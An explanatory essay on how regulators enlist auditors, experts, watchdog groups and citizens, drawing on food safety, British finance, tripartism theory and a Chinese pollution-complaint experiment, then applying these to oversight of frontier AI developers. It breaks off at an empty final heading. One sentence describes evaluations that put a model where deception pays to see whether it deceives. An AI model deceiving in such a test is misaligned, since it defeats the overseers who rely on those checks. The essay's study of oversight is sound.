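# Enlisting third parties in regulation, and what it means for AI oversight

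## Why regulators enlist outsiders, and what those outsiders do

Regulation is a sustained attempt to change how people or organisations behave, usually by setting rules, checking who follows them and acting against those who do not. The body that sets the rules is the regulator, and the firm or person whose behaviour it wants to change is the target. Regulators rarely do all of this alone. Accountants check the books of listed companies, and insurers may demand sprinklers before they cover a factory. Scholars call such third parties intermediaries, and they call bringing them in enlistment or enrolment. A regulator can enlist intermediaries by contract, by legal duty or by relying on what they already do.

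Governments that want to oversee the developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are considering similar arrangements. Most experience with them so far comes from older fields, including food and finance.

### A food agency with too few inspectors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for the safety of nearly 80 per cent of the American food supply. In the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, Congress told the agency to inspect more foreign food facilities each year, rising to 19,200 in 2016. The FDA has treated that figure as its annual target ever since but has never come close to meeting it. According to *FDA Food Safety Inspections* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the FDA averaged 917 foreign inspections a year between fiscal years 2018 and 2023, about 5 per cent of the target. Some 125,000 foreign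 facilities were subject to inspection in 2023, so visiting each of them once at that rate would take about 136 years.

Shortages of money and staff explain much of the gap. A foreign inspection takes two to five days and costs about $38,700 on average, so meeting the full target would cost more than $740 million a year. Food Safety Magazine reported that the agency had 432 inspectors in July 2024, and officials said they needed more. Distance also weakens the inspections that do happen. FDA inspectors arrive unannounced at American plants but generally notify foreign ones, because a wasted trip abroad is expensive, and this gives foreign plants time to prepare.

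The FDA uses outside inspectors. It contracts with US states and Puerto Rico to inspect domestic plants, and abroad it can rely on officials of governments with which it has agreements. The FDA's *Accreditation of Third-Party Certification Bodies to Conduct Food Safety Audits* (2015) sets the terms for a third group, private auditors. The FDA's *Accredited Third-Party Certification Program* describes how the scheme works. The agency recognises accreditation bodies, which accredit certification bodies by formally finding them competent and independent. The certification bodies then audit foreign food facilities and issue certificates to those that pass.

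Their auditors conduct two kinds of audit, according to the FDA's *Key Facts about the Accredited Third-Party Certification Program*. Auditors help a facility prepare in a consultative audit. The certification body need not send that report to the FDA, but it must keep records that the agency can request. Auditors judge whether the facility meets American food safety law in a regulatory audit, the only kind that can lead to a certificate.

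The scheme is voluntary and has extended the FDA's reach only modestly. A private auditor's certificate has two uses, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *The Battle between Public and Private Food Safety Standards*. It can help qualify food for a programme that speeds entry into the United States, and in specific circumstances the FDA can demand one before it lets a food in. Neither use comes close to replacing the roughly 18,000 inspections the agency misses each year, so it still needs inspectors. The remedies GAO recommended concern the FDA's own staffing, targets and management.

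Other regulators have enough people to visit every firm but lack the expertise to understand what they see. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks, insurers and markets in the early 2000s, had wide legal powers to demand information but still struggled to get the information that mattered. It also had trouble matching the firms' expertise because they paid much better. Its competence depended partly on the labour market, since it could hire and keep good people more easily when investment banks cut jobs.

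### How the idea developed

The criminologist Peter Grabosky wrote an early general account of the subject in 1995, in an article on using non-governmental resources to foster compliance. He pointed out that government agencies are only one part of any regulatory system, and that businesses, professionals and campaigners also shape what firms do. A government can use that influence, but doing so carries some risk because these outsiders have their own purposes.

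Neil Gunningham and Grabosky built this into a theory of regulatory design in *Smart Regulation* (1998), a book mainly about environmental policy. They started from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator begins at the broad base with advice and persuasion, and moves up to fines and the loss of a licence only if a firm keeps breaking the rules. Gunningham and Grabosky gave the pyramid three sides: the state, the firm and its industry (through self-regulation), and third parties. Pressure can increase on any side or shift from one to another. If a trade association fails to discipline a polluting member, the member's bank might refuse a loan, or the environment agency might prosecute. A weak agency can therefore bring about a severe sanction through another party, if that party is willing to act.

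In *Enrolling actors in regulatory systems* (2003), Julia Black, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, asked who has the capacity to regulate and how a system makes use of them. Most writers on regulation had asked which tools a regulator should use. *Mapping the Contours of Contemporary Financial Services Regulation* (2003) then applied her method to Britain, where the government had recently merged most financial regulation into the Financial Services Authority (FSA). Black found that the work was spread among stock exchanges, trade associations, auditors, actuaries, ratings agencies and the panel that polices company takeovers. The FSA relied on all of them, even though the system looked centralised on paper.

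Her central concept is regulatory capacity. To have it, an actor needs resources, and conditions must make it likely that the actor will use those resources for the regulator's goals. Black lists six kinds of resource:

- information
- expertise
- money
- authority and legitimacy
- organisational capacity
- strategic position, meaning a hold over something the target needs

An actor may have every resource on the list and still lack regulatory capacity under this definition, because it has reasons to use those resources for something else.

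Black illustrates this method with the appointed actuary. British law required each life insurer to appoint an actuary, who certified that the company could meet its promises to policyholders. Regulators relied on that certificate instead of conducting their own detailed investigations. The actuary had the expertise, and the law gave the actuary access and standing. But as competition among insurers grew, some companies gave the post to a senior executive who also had business targets to meet. These actuaries had the same skills but lacked the independence that regulators were counting on. This happened at Equitable Life, the insurer whose troubles led to several official inquiries.

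The FSA proposed to move the actuary's responsibilities to the company's board. Black thought this wasted a useful outsider. She preferred to keep the actuary, bar them from certain executive posts and have another actuary review their work. She also doubted that the FSA's plan would change much in practice, since a board would still rely on its actuary's advice whoever was formally responsible. Whether or not her remedy was better, her diagnosis applies more widely. A regulator that chose its intermediary well ten years ago may now be relying on someone whose incentives have changed.

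### Regulator, intermediary, target

Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal gave these ideas their most general form in *Introducing regulatory intermediaries* (2017). They observed that people usually picture regulation as a relationship between two parties, a regulator (R) and a target (T). They added a third, the intermediary (I), to form the RIT model, which they set out in full in a companion article, *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*. The regulator in the model need not be a state agency. AAPSS's *About this issue* (2017), the publisher's introduction to the volume containing both articles, describes the model as covering all forms of regulation, so it also applies to a private body that sets a standard for sustainable timber.

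In the simplest case, the regulator sets a rule, the intermediary helps the rule take effect, and the target changes its behaviour. In the food scheme, the regulator is the FDA, the intermediary is the certification body, and the target is the foreign plant. The intermediary may help either the regulator or the target. In a regulatory audit, the certification body helps the FDA find out about the plant, and in a consultative audit, it helps the plant meet the FDA's rules.

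An intermediary is worth enlisting for what it has and the regulator lacks. The model names four such capacities.

*Operational capacity* is the staff, offices and reach needed to do the work. An auditor who lives near a foreign cannery can visit it for far less than an inspector who flies in from the United States.

*Expertise* is the specialist knowledge that the task demands, such as an actuary's ability to value promises that fall due in forty years.

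*Independence* is freedom from the target's control, and sometimes from the regulator's too. Without it a report is worth little, however skilled its author.

*Legitimacy* is other people's readiness to accept the intermediary's judgement. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors that writes international standards, gained some legitimacy by consulting countries outside its membership. Black judged that this was making those countries more likely to adopt its standards.

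Few outsiders have all four, and Black's concept of strategic position explains why even those who do may achieve little. Management consultants know a great deal about how banks behave, but a bank that dislikes their advice can hire other consultants, and confidentiality stops them from telling the regulator what they saw in any one firm. Black concluded that consultants could usefully do little beyond passing on general, anonymous information and educating their clients.

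Intermediaries can take on work at every stage of regulation. When a society is deciding what to regulate, a campaign group or a scientist may put a hazard on the agenda. Others write or interpret the rules. The FSA, for example, chose to rely on an industry steering group's guidance about how banks should check their customers' identity instead of writing its own. Auditors and whistleblowers supply information about who is complying. Some intermediaries also enforce the rules. When a bidder defies the Takeover Panel, the City of London's body for policing company takeovers, other firms may "cold shoulder" the bidder, or refuse to deal with it.

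Information also flows back to the regulator. An auditor who visits fifty plants learns which rules managers misunderstand and which hazards the rules leave out, and the regulator can use this to improve the rules. Black gives an odd example of this going wrong. A credit ratings agency had included the FSA's own risk scores for financial firms in its ratings. Those scores measured the danger a firm posed to the FSA's legal objectives. They multiplied the chance of harm by its size, so a large, sound bank could score as riskier than a small, shaky one. The agency mistook them for a measure of financial weakness. If the FSA had then consulted the ratings as an outside opinion, it would have been getting back a distorted version of its own view. The FSA noticed the problem, but a regulator that knew less about its intermediary's methods might not have.

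The private outsiders who do this work in or around a market fall into five groups.

| Group | What they do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors, assurers, accreditors and certifiers | Vouch for a state of affairs, such as compliance with a standard | Financial auditors; food certification bodies |
| Knowledge and compliance intermediaries | Advise firms on what the rules mean and how to meet them | Lawyers; consultants; sellers of compliance software |
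| Gatekeepers | Control something that a firm needs in order to operate | Insurers; auditors, where the law requires audited accounts |
| Measurers and modellers | Produce the ratings, indices and models that others rely on | Credit ratings agencies |
| Market-based standard setters | Make good practice a condition of doing business | Insurers; large buyers in a supply chain |

The groups overlap. An auditor vouches for a company's accounts and, where the law requires a signed audit, can also block the company's access to the market. The table leaves out third parties that are not mainly commercial, notably public-interest groups, academic researchers and professional bodies. Several of the best-known proposals depend on them, including tripartism, which gives public-interest groups a formal role in enforcement.

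### Why this is more than delegation

Economists and political scientists have an older way to describe such arrangements, in which a principal with a task and the authority to carry it out hires an agent to do it. The agent knows more than the principal about its own effort and may shirk or pursue its own ends. The principal responds by monitoring the agent, improving its incentives or threatening to dismiss it. The FDA's contract with a state inspectorate fits this description reasonably well.

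Many other arrangements do not fit the principal-agent model, and the first reason is that intermediaries often have authority of their own. The Takeover Panel had built up its standing over decades before the FSA existed. After the FSA endorsed the Panel's rules, the Panel could call on the FSA's legal powers of investigation and enforcement, while the FSA relied on the Panel to police takeovers, so it is hard to say which was the principal. Intermediaries may also make rules, not just apply them. *The Taming of the Stew* (Lytton, 2017) finds this in food safety, and describes rule-makers bringing in further intermediaries to check the first.

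The regulator does not always choose the intermediary. In *Enriching the RIT framework*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal draw attention to who selects intermediaries and how, and to the variety of goals that intermediaries pursue. A firm that picks and pays its own auditor has influence over that auditor, which is easy to overlook in the principal-agent model, with its single principal.

A regulator can have responsibility without control, as happened with British stock exchanges. Under a 1986 law, recognised exchanges set rules for their members, watched trading and punished breaches. The Securities and Investments Board, the FSA's predecessor, oversaw the system, and the public expected it to step in when an exchange did the job badly. Black points out that it had no legal power to make an exchange act differently. A textbook principal would have had that power from the start. The exchanges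 were also becoming less suitable as regulators. They were competing with new trading platforms that some of their own members ran, and they were turning from mutual bodies into profit-seeking companies. Parliament eventually gave the FSA power to issue directions to the exchanges, and the London Stock Exchange lost its role in admitting securities to the official list.

### From contract to tacit reliance

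How a regulator enlists an outsider affects how much the regulator can ask of that outsider. A contract gives the regulator the most say over a defined task. For instance, the FSA contracted specialist firms to publish the announcements that listed companies must make.

The law can place duties on either the outsider or the regulated party. An appointed actuary, for example, must certify an insurer's reserves. A regulated party can be required to find an outsider, and it usually has to pay for one. Under section 166 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator can require a firm to commission a report from a skilled person, at the firm's expense, on questions that the regulator sets. The regulator gets specialist help without paying permanent salaries, although its staff still have to read the report and act on it.

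The law can also encourage outsiders to help without requiring them to. Britain protects employees who report malpractice, which brings in information that inspectors would not find. Companies that followed certain Takeover Panel disclosure rules gained a "safe harbour", a defence against a charge of market abuse. This gave them another reason to obey the Panel, which was separate from the Financial Services Authority.

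Orchestration is looser still. The regulator steers independent bodies towards its goal through support and persuasion rather than commands. It might share information with them, endorse their work or help them to meet. Early in a review of personal pensions, for example, the FSA used trade associations to tell firms what it expected of them. Persuasion may also be backed by a threat. Britain's banks ran their own code for dealing with customers, knowing that the FSA had reserve powers to take over if the code failed.

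Tacit reliance is at the far end, where the regulator assumes that others will act. It expects insurers to charge reckless firms more, or investors to shun them, and may never speak to either. This expectation can be too optimistic. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank publish reports on how well countries observe financial standards, partly so that markets will reward the better-run ones. In a survey of market participants, an international bond trader called the information in these reports "a small detail in an ocean of institutional imperfection and political dynamics". Black adds that traders often decide by stories and rules of thumb, so a regulator cannot count on them to use a report just because it exists.

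Tacit reliance requires almost nothing of a regulator, so it is easy to overlook. A regulator may not know how much it depends on an insurer or a ratings agency until that body changes its policy or fails. Black therefore urged the FSA to list the outsiders it relied on and to count their possible failure among the risks to its own objectives. The advice applies to every form of enlistment, but it matters most where no contract or statute records the dependence.

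### Why AI invites the approach

The companies that matter most for AI oversight are frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A regulator of these companies has a problem much more like the FSA's than the FDA's, because there are few enough of them for a small team to visit them all, but it is difficult to understand what they are doing.

The people who know how an AI model was trained and how it behaved in internal tests mostly work for the company that built it. A government can try to hire them, but it faces the same pay gap the FSA did, and there is no reason to expect the gap to be smaller in AI. Universities, research institutes and specialist testing firms have some of the expertise governments lack, and can sometimes attract people who would not join a government department.

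Developers also treat their training methods and their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, as trade secrets. Some test results could help people misuse a system, so even a developer with nothing to hide has reason not to publish everything. This secrecy limits what journalists, customers and rival firms can find out on their own. An outsider given access under a duty of confidence can examine the material and report a conclusion without releasing the details. A company may also find it easier to accept such a person than to hand the same files to a government.

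Regulators also enlist outsiders because AI systems change quickly. A developer can release a model and alter it several times while a legislature is still amending a statute. The European Union's AI Act deals with part of this problem by requiring repeated checks. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes the sequence for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or border control. Once these duties apply, a provider will have to check its system against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment, then register it and sign a declaration before selling it. A substantial change to the system will require a new assessment. Organisations that use the system must monitor it and report serious incidents to the authorities. In the RIT model, these organisations are targets of the Act, but they are also intermediaries because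 they see the system at work when the regulator does not.

Fry doubts that sorting AI systems by risk is enough, because it requires estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and Fry thinks nobody can do this for some AI technologies. Fry recommends that regulators consider a more responsive approach with several instruments. This argument is about classification and supports the use of outsiders only indirectly. If harms are hard to estimate in advance, a regulator has more need of people who watch what systems do, and less reason to trust any single assessor.

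The same paper also helps show where outside help should stop. Fry lists five tasks in any risk-based system, taken from Black and Robert Baldwin. The regulator must decide who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risks, sort them into categories, and tie those categories to its institutions and resources. Outsiders can do much of the assessing, but a testing firm has no special standing to decide how much risk the public should accept.

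Evaluations and audits are different kinds of outside checks on AI, though people often use the words loosely. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. An evaluator might give a model a series of hacking tasks and record how many it completes, or put it in a situation where it would benefit from deception and see whether it deceives. An audit is an independent check of a company's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. An auditor might check whether the developer ran the hacking tests it reported, whether it ran them on the version it released, and what its managers did with the results. An evaluation can be part of an audit, but on its own it shows very little about the company.

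AI regulators cannot yet borrow everything from food auditing, which has settled methods for detecting known hazards and many certifiers for a plant to choose from. AI auditors are fewer and have newer standards, and they may depend on the developer for access, computing power or fees. Expertise is the obvious reason to enlist them, but independence may be the hardest of the RIT model's four capacities to secure. Black's warning that capacity changes also applies here. An evaluator whose tests were demanding last year may now be setting tasks that every new model passes, and a regulator needs enough expertise of its own to notice.

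## Public-interest groups and citizens as watchdogs

Campaign groups, trade unions and private citizens have less formal power than most of the outsiders a regulator can enlist. They usually have no contract with the regulator and no legal duty to help it. But they often have a strong reason to want the law enforced, because they or their members breathe the air or work the machines that the law covers. They can also embarrass a regulator that does nothing.

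The best-known proposal for using public-interest groups as watchdogs is tripartism, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite presented in the article *Tripartism* (1991) and then at greater length in the book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The book defines tripartism as a policy that gives a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the same standing (legal right) to sue or prosecute as the regulator.

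Their simplest example is a unionised factory. An elected safety representative walks round with the government inspector, attends the meeting at the end of the visit and receives a copy of the report. If the inspector fails to shut down a dangerous machine, the representative can take that enforcement action instead. Most Australian states had recently reformed their workplace safety laws along these lines.

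### A game between an agency and a factory

Ayres and Braithwaite borrow a model from the political scientist John Scholz, in which an environmental agency and a factory each choose whether to cooperate. A cooperative agency monitors lightly and overlooks technical breaches, while a cooperative factory cuts pollution by whatever method works best, even where the rules do not require it. Scholz illustrates the model with figures for the sulphur removed from the air each year and the factory's annual costs.

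| | Agency cooperates | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory cooperates** | 100 tons removed; factory pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; factory pays $4 million |
| **Factory evades** | 50 tons removed; factory pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; factory pays $3 million |

If the agency and the factory meet only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Regardless of what the other does, the agency removes 25 more tons by enforcing strictly and the factory saves $1 million by evading, so the agency enforces strictly and the factory evades. The factory then follows only the letter of the rules and ignores better ways of cleaning its smoke, paying $3 million to remove 75 tons. Both sides would have preferred to remove 100 tons for $2 million.

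Repeated dealings can make cooperation worthwhile for both sides. Suppose the agency plays tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying whatever the factory did last time. A factory that turns to evasion saves $1 million this year but pays an extra $1 million in every later year. Whether evasion is worthwhile depends on how much weight the factory gives to the future. This weight is the discount parameter, δ, which reflects both a player's patience and the chance that the two will meet again.

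Cooperation can last if δ, the weight each player gives next year's payoff relative to this year's, is greater than both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). Here T is the payoff from exploiting a cooperative partner, R from mutual cooperation, P from mutual hostility, and S from cooperating while the partner does not. With Scholz's figures, both fractions equal one half for each player, so each must value next year's payoff more than half as much as this year's.

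### How closeness leads to capture

Grabosky and Braithwaite had earlier studied 96 Australian regulatory agencies. Agencies were more cooperative, and less inclined to prosecute, when they dealt with few firms in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. This fits the model, because inspectors and managers who expect to meet again have reason to cooperate.

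The same conditions also make it easier for a firm to capture its regulator. A manager has time to find out whether an inspector will take a bribe, and a corrupt inspector can collect one on every visit. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this with police corruption, which is more common in squads that deal with gambling and prostitution than among officers who chase burglars. Agencies often respond by rotating their inspectors or leaving them less discretion, which makes capture harder but also makes it harder to build a cooperative relationship.

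The model represents capture as a change in what the agency wants. A captured agency's payoff is α times the firm's payoff plus (1 − α) times the agency's original payoff. An independent agency has an α of 0, and an agency that wants exactly what the firm wants has an α of 1. Suppose removing a ton of sulphur is worth $40,000, so 25 tons are worth $1 million. With Scholz's figures, an agency whose α rises above one-third would rather leave an evading factory alone than punish it, and no longer wants to make extra demands on a factory that is already cooperating.

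The second effect is useful, so Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that some capture is good. In what they call efficient capture, the agency and factory start out hostile, but the agency becomes more sympathetic and drops its unreasonable demands, so the two can move to mutual cooperation. Sulphur removal rises from 75 tons to 100 and the factory saves $1 million. In inefficient capture, the two are already cooperating and the agency starts to tolerate evasion, so removal falls from 100 tons to 50. In zero-sum capture, the two are hostile and the agency gives up and lets the factory evade. Removal falls from 75 tons to 50 while the factory saves $2 million, and society as a whole may gain or lose. But a factory would always rather evade than cooperate if the agency will let it.

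### What the third player changes

A group with standing can take an evading factory to court when the agency will not. The factory, which had expected to pay $1 million, then faces the $3 million cost of strict enforcement. To evade safely, it must win over the agency and every group with standing, since any of them can sue. Each extra group raises the cost of lobbying without raising the reward for evasion. Some campaigners also can't be bribed. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that any company would be foolish enough to try to bribe Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate.

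The group also puts pressure on the agency. Officials know the group has seen the file and can expose them if they do nothing. This can help an honest inspector stay on good terms with a firm, because the inspector can point out that the group will act if the agency does not.

Groups may also know things that inspectors do not. Suppose a nursing home promises that its residents' food will arrive hot. The inspector returns once a year, but the residents eat there every day, so they are the first to know if the home breaks its promise.

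The right to information also matters because a fully informed group can tell an honest factory from an evader and save its lawsuits for the evader. In the model, a group that cannot tell whether a factory is cooperating does better by attacking, because strict enforcement removes more sulphur either way. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore expect excluded groups to be more aggressive than included ones.

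### Groups that want a fight

This is a hopeful prediction, and Ayres and Braithwaite recognise that groups may have reasons to prefer conflict. A union leader can win votes with a glorious defeat, and an environmental group may lose donations if it becomes conciliatory. Scholz found some support for this worry when he compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states. Enforcement prevented injuries better where it was cooperative but firm, and worse where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that weak enforcement may have caused the complaints that Scholz used to measure labour involvement, and that a right to complain gives labour very little participation.

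*Tripartism* supports its own view by citing powerful union federations in Australia and Sweden, which usually preferred steady gains to dramatic gestures. This evidence is thin. According to the paper, the Australian example rests on one author's four years of watching union leaders on a government planning council. The courts are a more dependable safeguard, because a group that sues an innocent firm still has to convince a judge.

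They worry less about narrow aims. The third party must be able to argue for the public interest that a statute protects, but it need not be selfless. For example, car rental companies might be good guardians of a law on the quality of cars, and flour millers might be the best critics of a deal that keeps wheat prices high. In a negotiation, a firm will push for less than the law requires. A group that pushes for more will usually bring the result closer to the law, unless its demands are much more extreme than the firm's.

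Unequal resources are a more serious problem. A company can send lawyers and engineers to every meeting, while a residents' council may have neither. Ayres and Braithwaite say tripartism will fail where the weaker party has no power base and no information base, so they want the state to pay for its technical and legal help.

On the workplace safety committees studied by the political scientist Joseph Rees, workers did not have as much power as managers. The two sides solved most problems quickly and often did more than the rules required. Going beyond the rules was valuable because the scheme's designers thought that enforcing them could prevent only 40 to 60 per cent of injuries that led to lost working time. In serious disputes, however, managers refused to make any change that workers could not show the rules required, and some workers gave way. Ayres and Braithwaite also doubt that most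 safety representatives would take action against their own employer, and think that salaried lawyers would probably have to do it.

### Who guards the guardians?

A firm can also capture a public-interest group by bribing its leaders or simply befriending them. A political party can do the same if the group's activists hope for a career in politics. Appointing another body to watch the group would not remove the problem, because that body could be captured too.

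Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the guardian's position contestable. They borrow the idea from an economic theory that prices can stay low even in a market with few sellers if those sellers fear that a new competitor will enter. Similarly, a group's leaders should fear that members will vote them out or that a rival group will take their seat. This requires members and rivals to know what deals the group has made. Ayres and Braithwaite do not expect many people to read the minutes, only enough to raise the alarm when something looks wrong.

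*Tripartism* gives the example of the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which one of the authors led. The federation had the resources to sit on only about 50 of the committees that wrote product standards. It sometimes declined a seat "for the time being" but asked for the drafts and minutes, so that the committee had to consider how the federation might react later. This threat takes less effort than attending every meeting, but it works only if the group could turn up when needed. The article also concedes that few real markets are contestable, and that several studies had found American airline routes did not fit the theory. A field with only one well-funded watchdog may not be contestable either.

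The authors call their case "purely theoretical" and ask others to find out where it holds. One critical article, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argues that they underestimate the subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their reforms are therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare. The authors' examples tend to come from workplaces and nursing homes, where the people at risk are easy to identify and know the place well. It is much less obvious who should take part when a harm would fall on the whole public.

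A group that watches only the government will also miss decisions that private intermediaries make. Walters (2023), in *Reclaiming Regulatory Intermediation for the Public*, worries that private bodies that audit firms or write standards can bring a managerial outlook to work that should reflect public values. Drawing on cases from the energy sector, Walters proposes a Private Administrative Procedure Act that would require these bodies to let the public take part in and challenge their decisions, much as American agencies must. An Office of the Public Interest would enforce the new procedures and set minimum standards of care for the public.

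Walters accepts that people disagree about what the public interest is, and tries to make room for that disagreement instead of settling it. The proposal extends Ayres and Braithwaite's idea of contestability from campaign groups to auditors and standard-setters. It would not by itself give citizens the money or expertise to use their new rights. A well-staffed public office could help most with this.

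### Citizen complaints in China

*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) tested one part of the theory, whether public pressure makes regulators act, in a large field experiment in China. The experiment used the country's network of automatic pollution monitors, which published readings hourly from 24,620 large plants. These plants produced more than 75 per cent of China's industrial emissions. Regulators could already see which plants were breaking the law, but more than a third of the plants had violated a standard at some point in 2019.

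The researchers randomly assigned about one-seventh of the plants to a control group, five-sevenths to private appeals and one-seventh to public appeals. From May to December 2020, they checked the readings every day. When a plant in the private group broke a standard, a volunteer complained to the local environmental bureau by direct message, official website or hotline, or telephoned the plant itself. When a plant in the public group did so, a volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the bureau. The wording was much the same in both groups. Volunteers responded to nearly 3,000 violations.

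Public appeals cut violations by more than 60 per cent compared with the control group, and private appeals cut them by about 25 per cent. Plants in the public group also reduced the concentration of sulphur dioxide in their emissions by 12.2 per cent, and chemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of water pollution, fell by 3.7 per cent.

The complaints contained no new facts about pollution, so the researchers looked for another explanation. They paid a social media firm to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to some of the Weibo posts, which otherwise got fewer than one on average. This made bureaus 40 per cent more likely to reply and nearly 65 per cent more likely to investigate on site. Local officials had told the researchers that politicians wanted growth and often discouraged strict enforcement, but that social unrest could end an official's career. Buntaine and colleagues conclude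 that public appeals seem to have shifted regulators' attention from growth towards avoiding unrest.

A bureau that responds to complaints might neglect the plants nobody complains about. To test this, the researchers placed 95 per cent of plants in the appeal groups in some cities and 70 per cent in others. They found no sign that the plants outside these groups polluted more. Sulphur dioxide in the surrounding air was 3.5 per cent lower in the 95 per cent cities, although the statistical evidence was fairly weak.

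These effects are large for such a cheap intervention, but several features of the Chinese system helped. The monitors gave citizens reliable, public readings to compare with a clear legal limit. Most large plants could comply quickly because they already owned the equipment they needed and sometimes switched it off to save money. VoxChina's *Social Media Engagement Increases Government Action, Decreases Pollution*, an article by the researchers, stresses that local governments feel accountable to publicly visible opinion. Officials with less fear of unrest might ignore the same posts. Officials might also grow used to the posts if they continued for more than eight months.

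Another weakness is that officials reacted to purchased "likes." Anyone with a little money could fake public concern this way, including a company that wanted to hurt a competitor. The experiment also tested only complaints. The volunteers had the regulator's data, but they could not take part in negotiations or prosecute.

### Watchdogs of AI developers

Groups that watch AI developers have less information than the Chinese volunteers, because they depend mostly on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade developers. No company scored above C+ in the July 2025 edition. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, tracks whether companies keep their promises. Sixteen companies promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish plans for managing severe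 risks, and the group checked which of them had done so.

Scorecards make it easier for journalists, investors and officials to compare companies. They are better at showing that a promised document is missing than that a published one is untrue. A company can also raise its grade by writing more about its safety work without doing more of it.

Groups can also complain to regulators. In 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave false information about a person and that OpenAI would not correct it. European data protection law lets non-profits file such complaints on a person's behalf. In the United States, anyone can ask the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, to investigate an AI company, but the agency does not have to act.

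Few groups have anything like the standing that Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, only the state's attorney general can seek penalties. A group that believes a developer has broken its published safety plan can send evidence to the attorney general but cannot sue under SB 53.

Groups faced the same obstacle when OpenAI, a company controlled by a non-profit, proposed to restructure its business. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and other groups petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to object. The attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025 after OpenAI accepted conditions. The groups helped keep the issue in public view, but it is hard to know how much they changed the outcome.

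The dispute also showed how vulnerable small watchdogs can be to legal pressure. In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers in the Musk case served subpoenas, legal demands for documents, on several non-profits that had criticised the company, including Encode and the Midas Project. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or directing its critics. Both groups denied that Musk funded them, and critics of the company called the subpoenas intimidation.

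It is reasonable to ask who pays a watchdog, since a rival company could capture one. Requiring watchdogs with a formal role to publish their main funders would be a better and much cheaper way to find out than a subpoena from the company under scrutiny. Even a group with nothing to hide must pay lawyers to answer a subpoena, and a group with a handful of staff may decide that criticism is too expensive.

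### Access to data under European law

European law gives outsiders stronger rights over social media than over AI. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers access to data for studying risks to society. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for non-public data, but they must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests, which leaves out many campaign groups and investigative journalists. Researchers at non-profits can still seek access to data that is already public on a platform. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

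Under the AI Act, developers must give technical documents to the authorities on request, but researchers and civil society have no general right to see data or test a model from the inside. People can complain to a national authority if they think somebody has broken the Act, but to make a good complaint they may need evidence that only the developer holds. The Digital Services Act can fill some of the gap where an AI system is part of a very large platform, but it does not cover a hiring tool that a company sells to employers.

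Extending access to approved researchers and civil society groups, at least for high-risk systems, would bring the AI Act closer to the first element of tripartism. But Ayres and Braithwaite's answer to capture depends on a group's members and rivals learning what it has agreed to. That is harder if the group must keep a developer's test results confidential, a problem that did not arise in their factory example. The group could still publish the terms of any deal it accepted and its reasons, so that rivals could challenge its judgement without seeing the results.

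## Independent experts and researchers

A campaign group can point out that an AI developer has not published a safety plan it promised. Judging whether a published plan would work takes technical skills that most of these groups lack, and the regulator may lack them too. The regulator can bring in an expert for one defined task. The value of the expert's opinion then depends on who set the questions, who chose and paid the expert, and who can read the answer.

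### Skilled persons in British finance

Britain's section 166 reviews settle all of these points. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over the supervision of firms' conduct from the FSA in 2013, orders a review when it is concerned about something inside a firm. The "skilled person" who carries it out is usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm. According to the FCA, the regulator still sets the questions and the firm still pays, as under the FSA, whichever of them makes the appointment.

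The FCA can appoint the skilled person itself, but more often the firm chooses one and the FCA approves the choice. A firm has a reason to pick a lenient reviewer, but the FCA can reject its choice. The FCA's rules also require the firm to sign a contract that lets the reviewer talk to the regulator directly, so the firm cannot use its position as the client to keep bad news from the FCA.

The FCA receives the report, seldom publishes it, and decides how to respond. In 2014 it ordered a review of how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated small businesses in financial trouble. The consultancy Promontory carried out the review and found that inappropriate treatment was widespread. The FCA published only a summary, and Parliament's Treasury Committee released the full report in 2018. Despite these findings, the FCA concluded that year that it had no power to discipline the managers responsible,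 largely because Parliament had left this kind of lending outside its remit.

The FCA used section 166 in 31 cases in 2025/26 and appointed the skilled person itself in five of them. Financial crime was the most common subject, with 12 reviews. Only three reviews concerned firms with a dedicated supervision team, which the FCA reserves for firms that could do the most damage. It seems to use outside experts mainly at firms where its own staff spend less time.

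The 19 reviews that finished that year cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each. Three insurance reviews cost only about £625,000 in total, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026), so the other 16 averaged about £2.9 million. A frontier developer could easily afford that. Finding reviewers would be harder, since even in British finance, with its large accountancy and consulting firms, just 11 firms shared all 31 reviews.

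### Four ways to examine an AI developer

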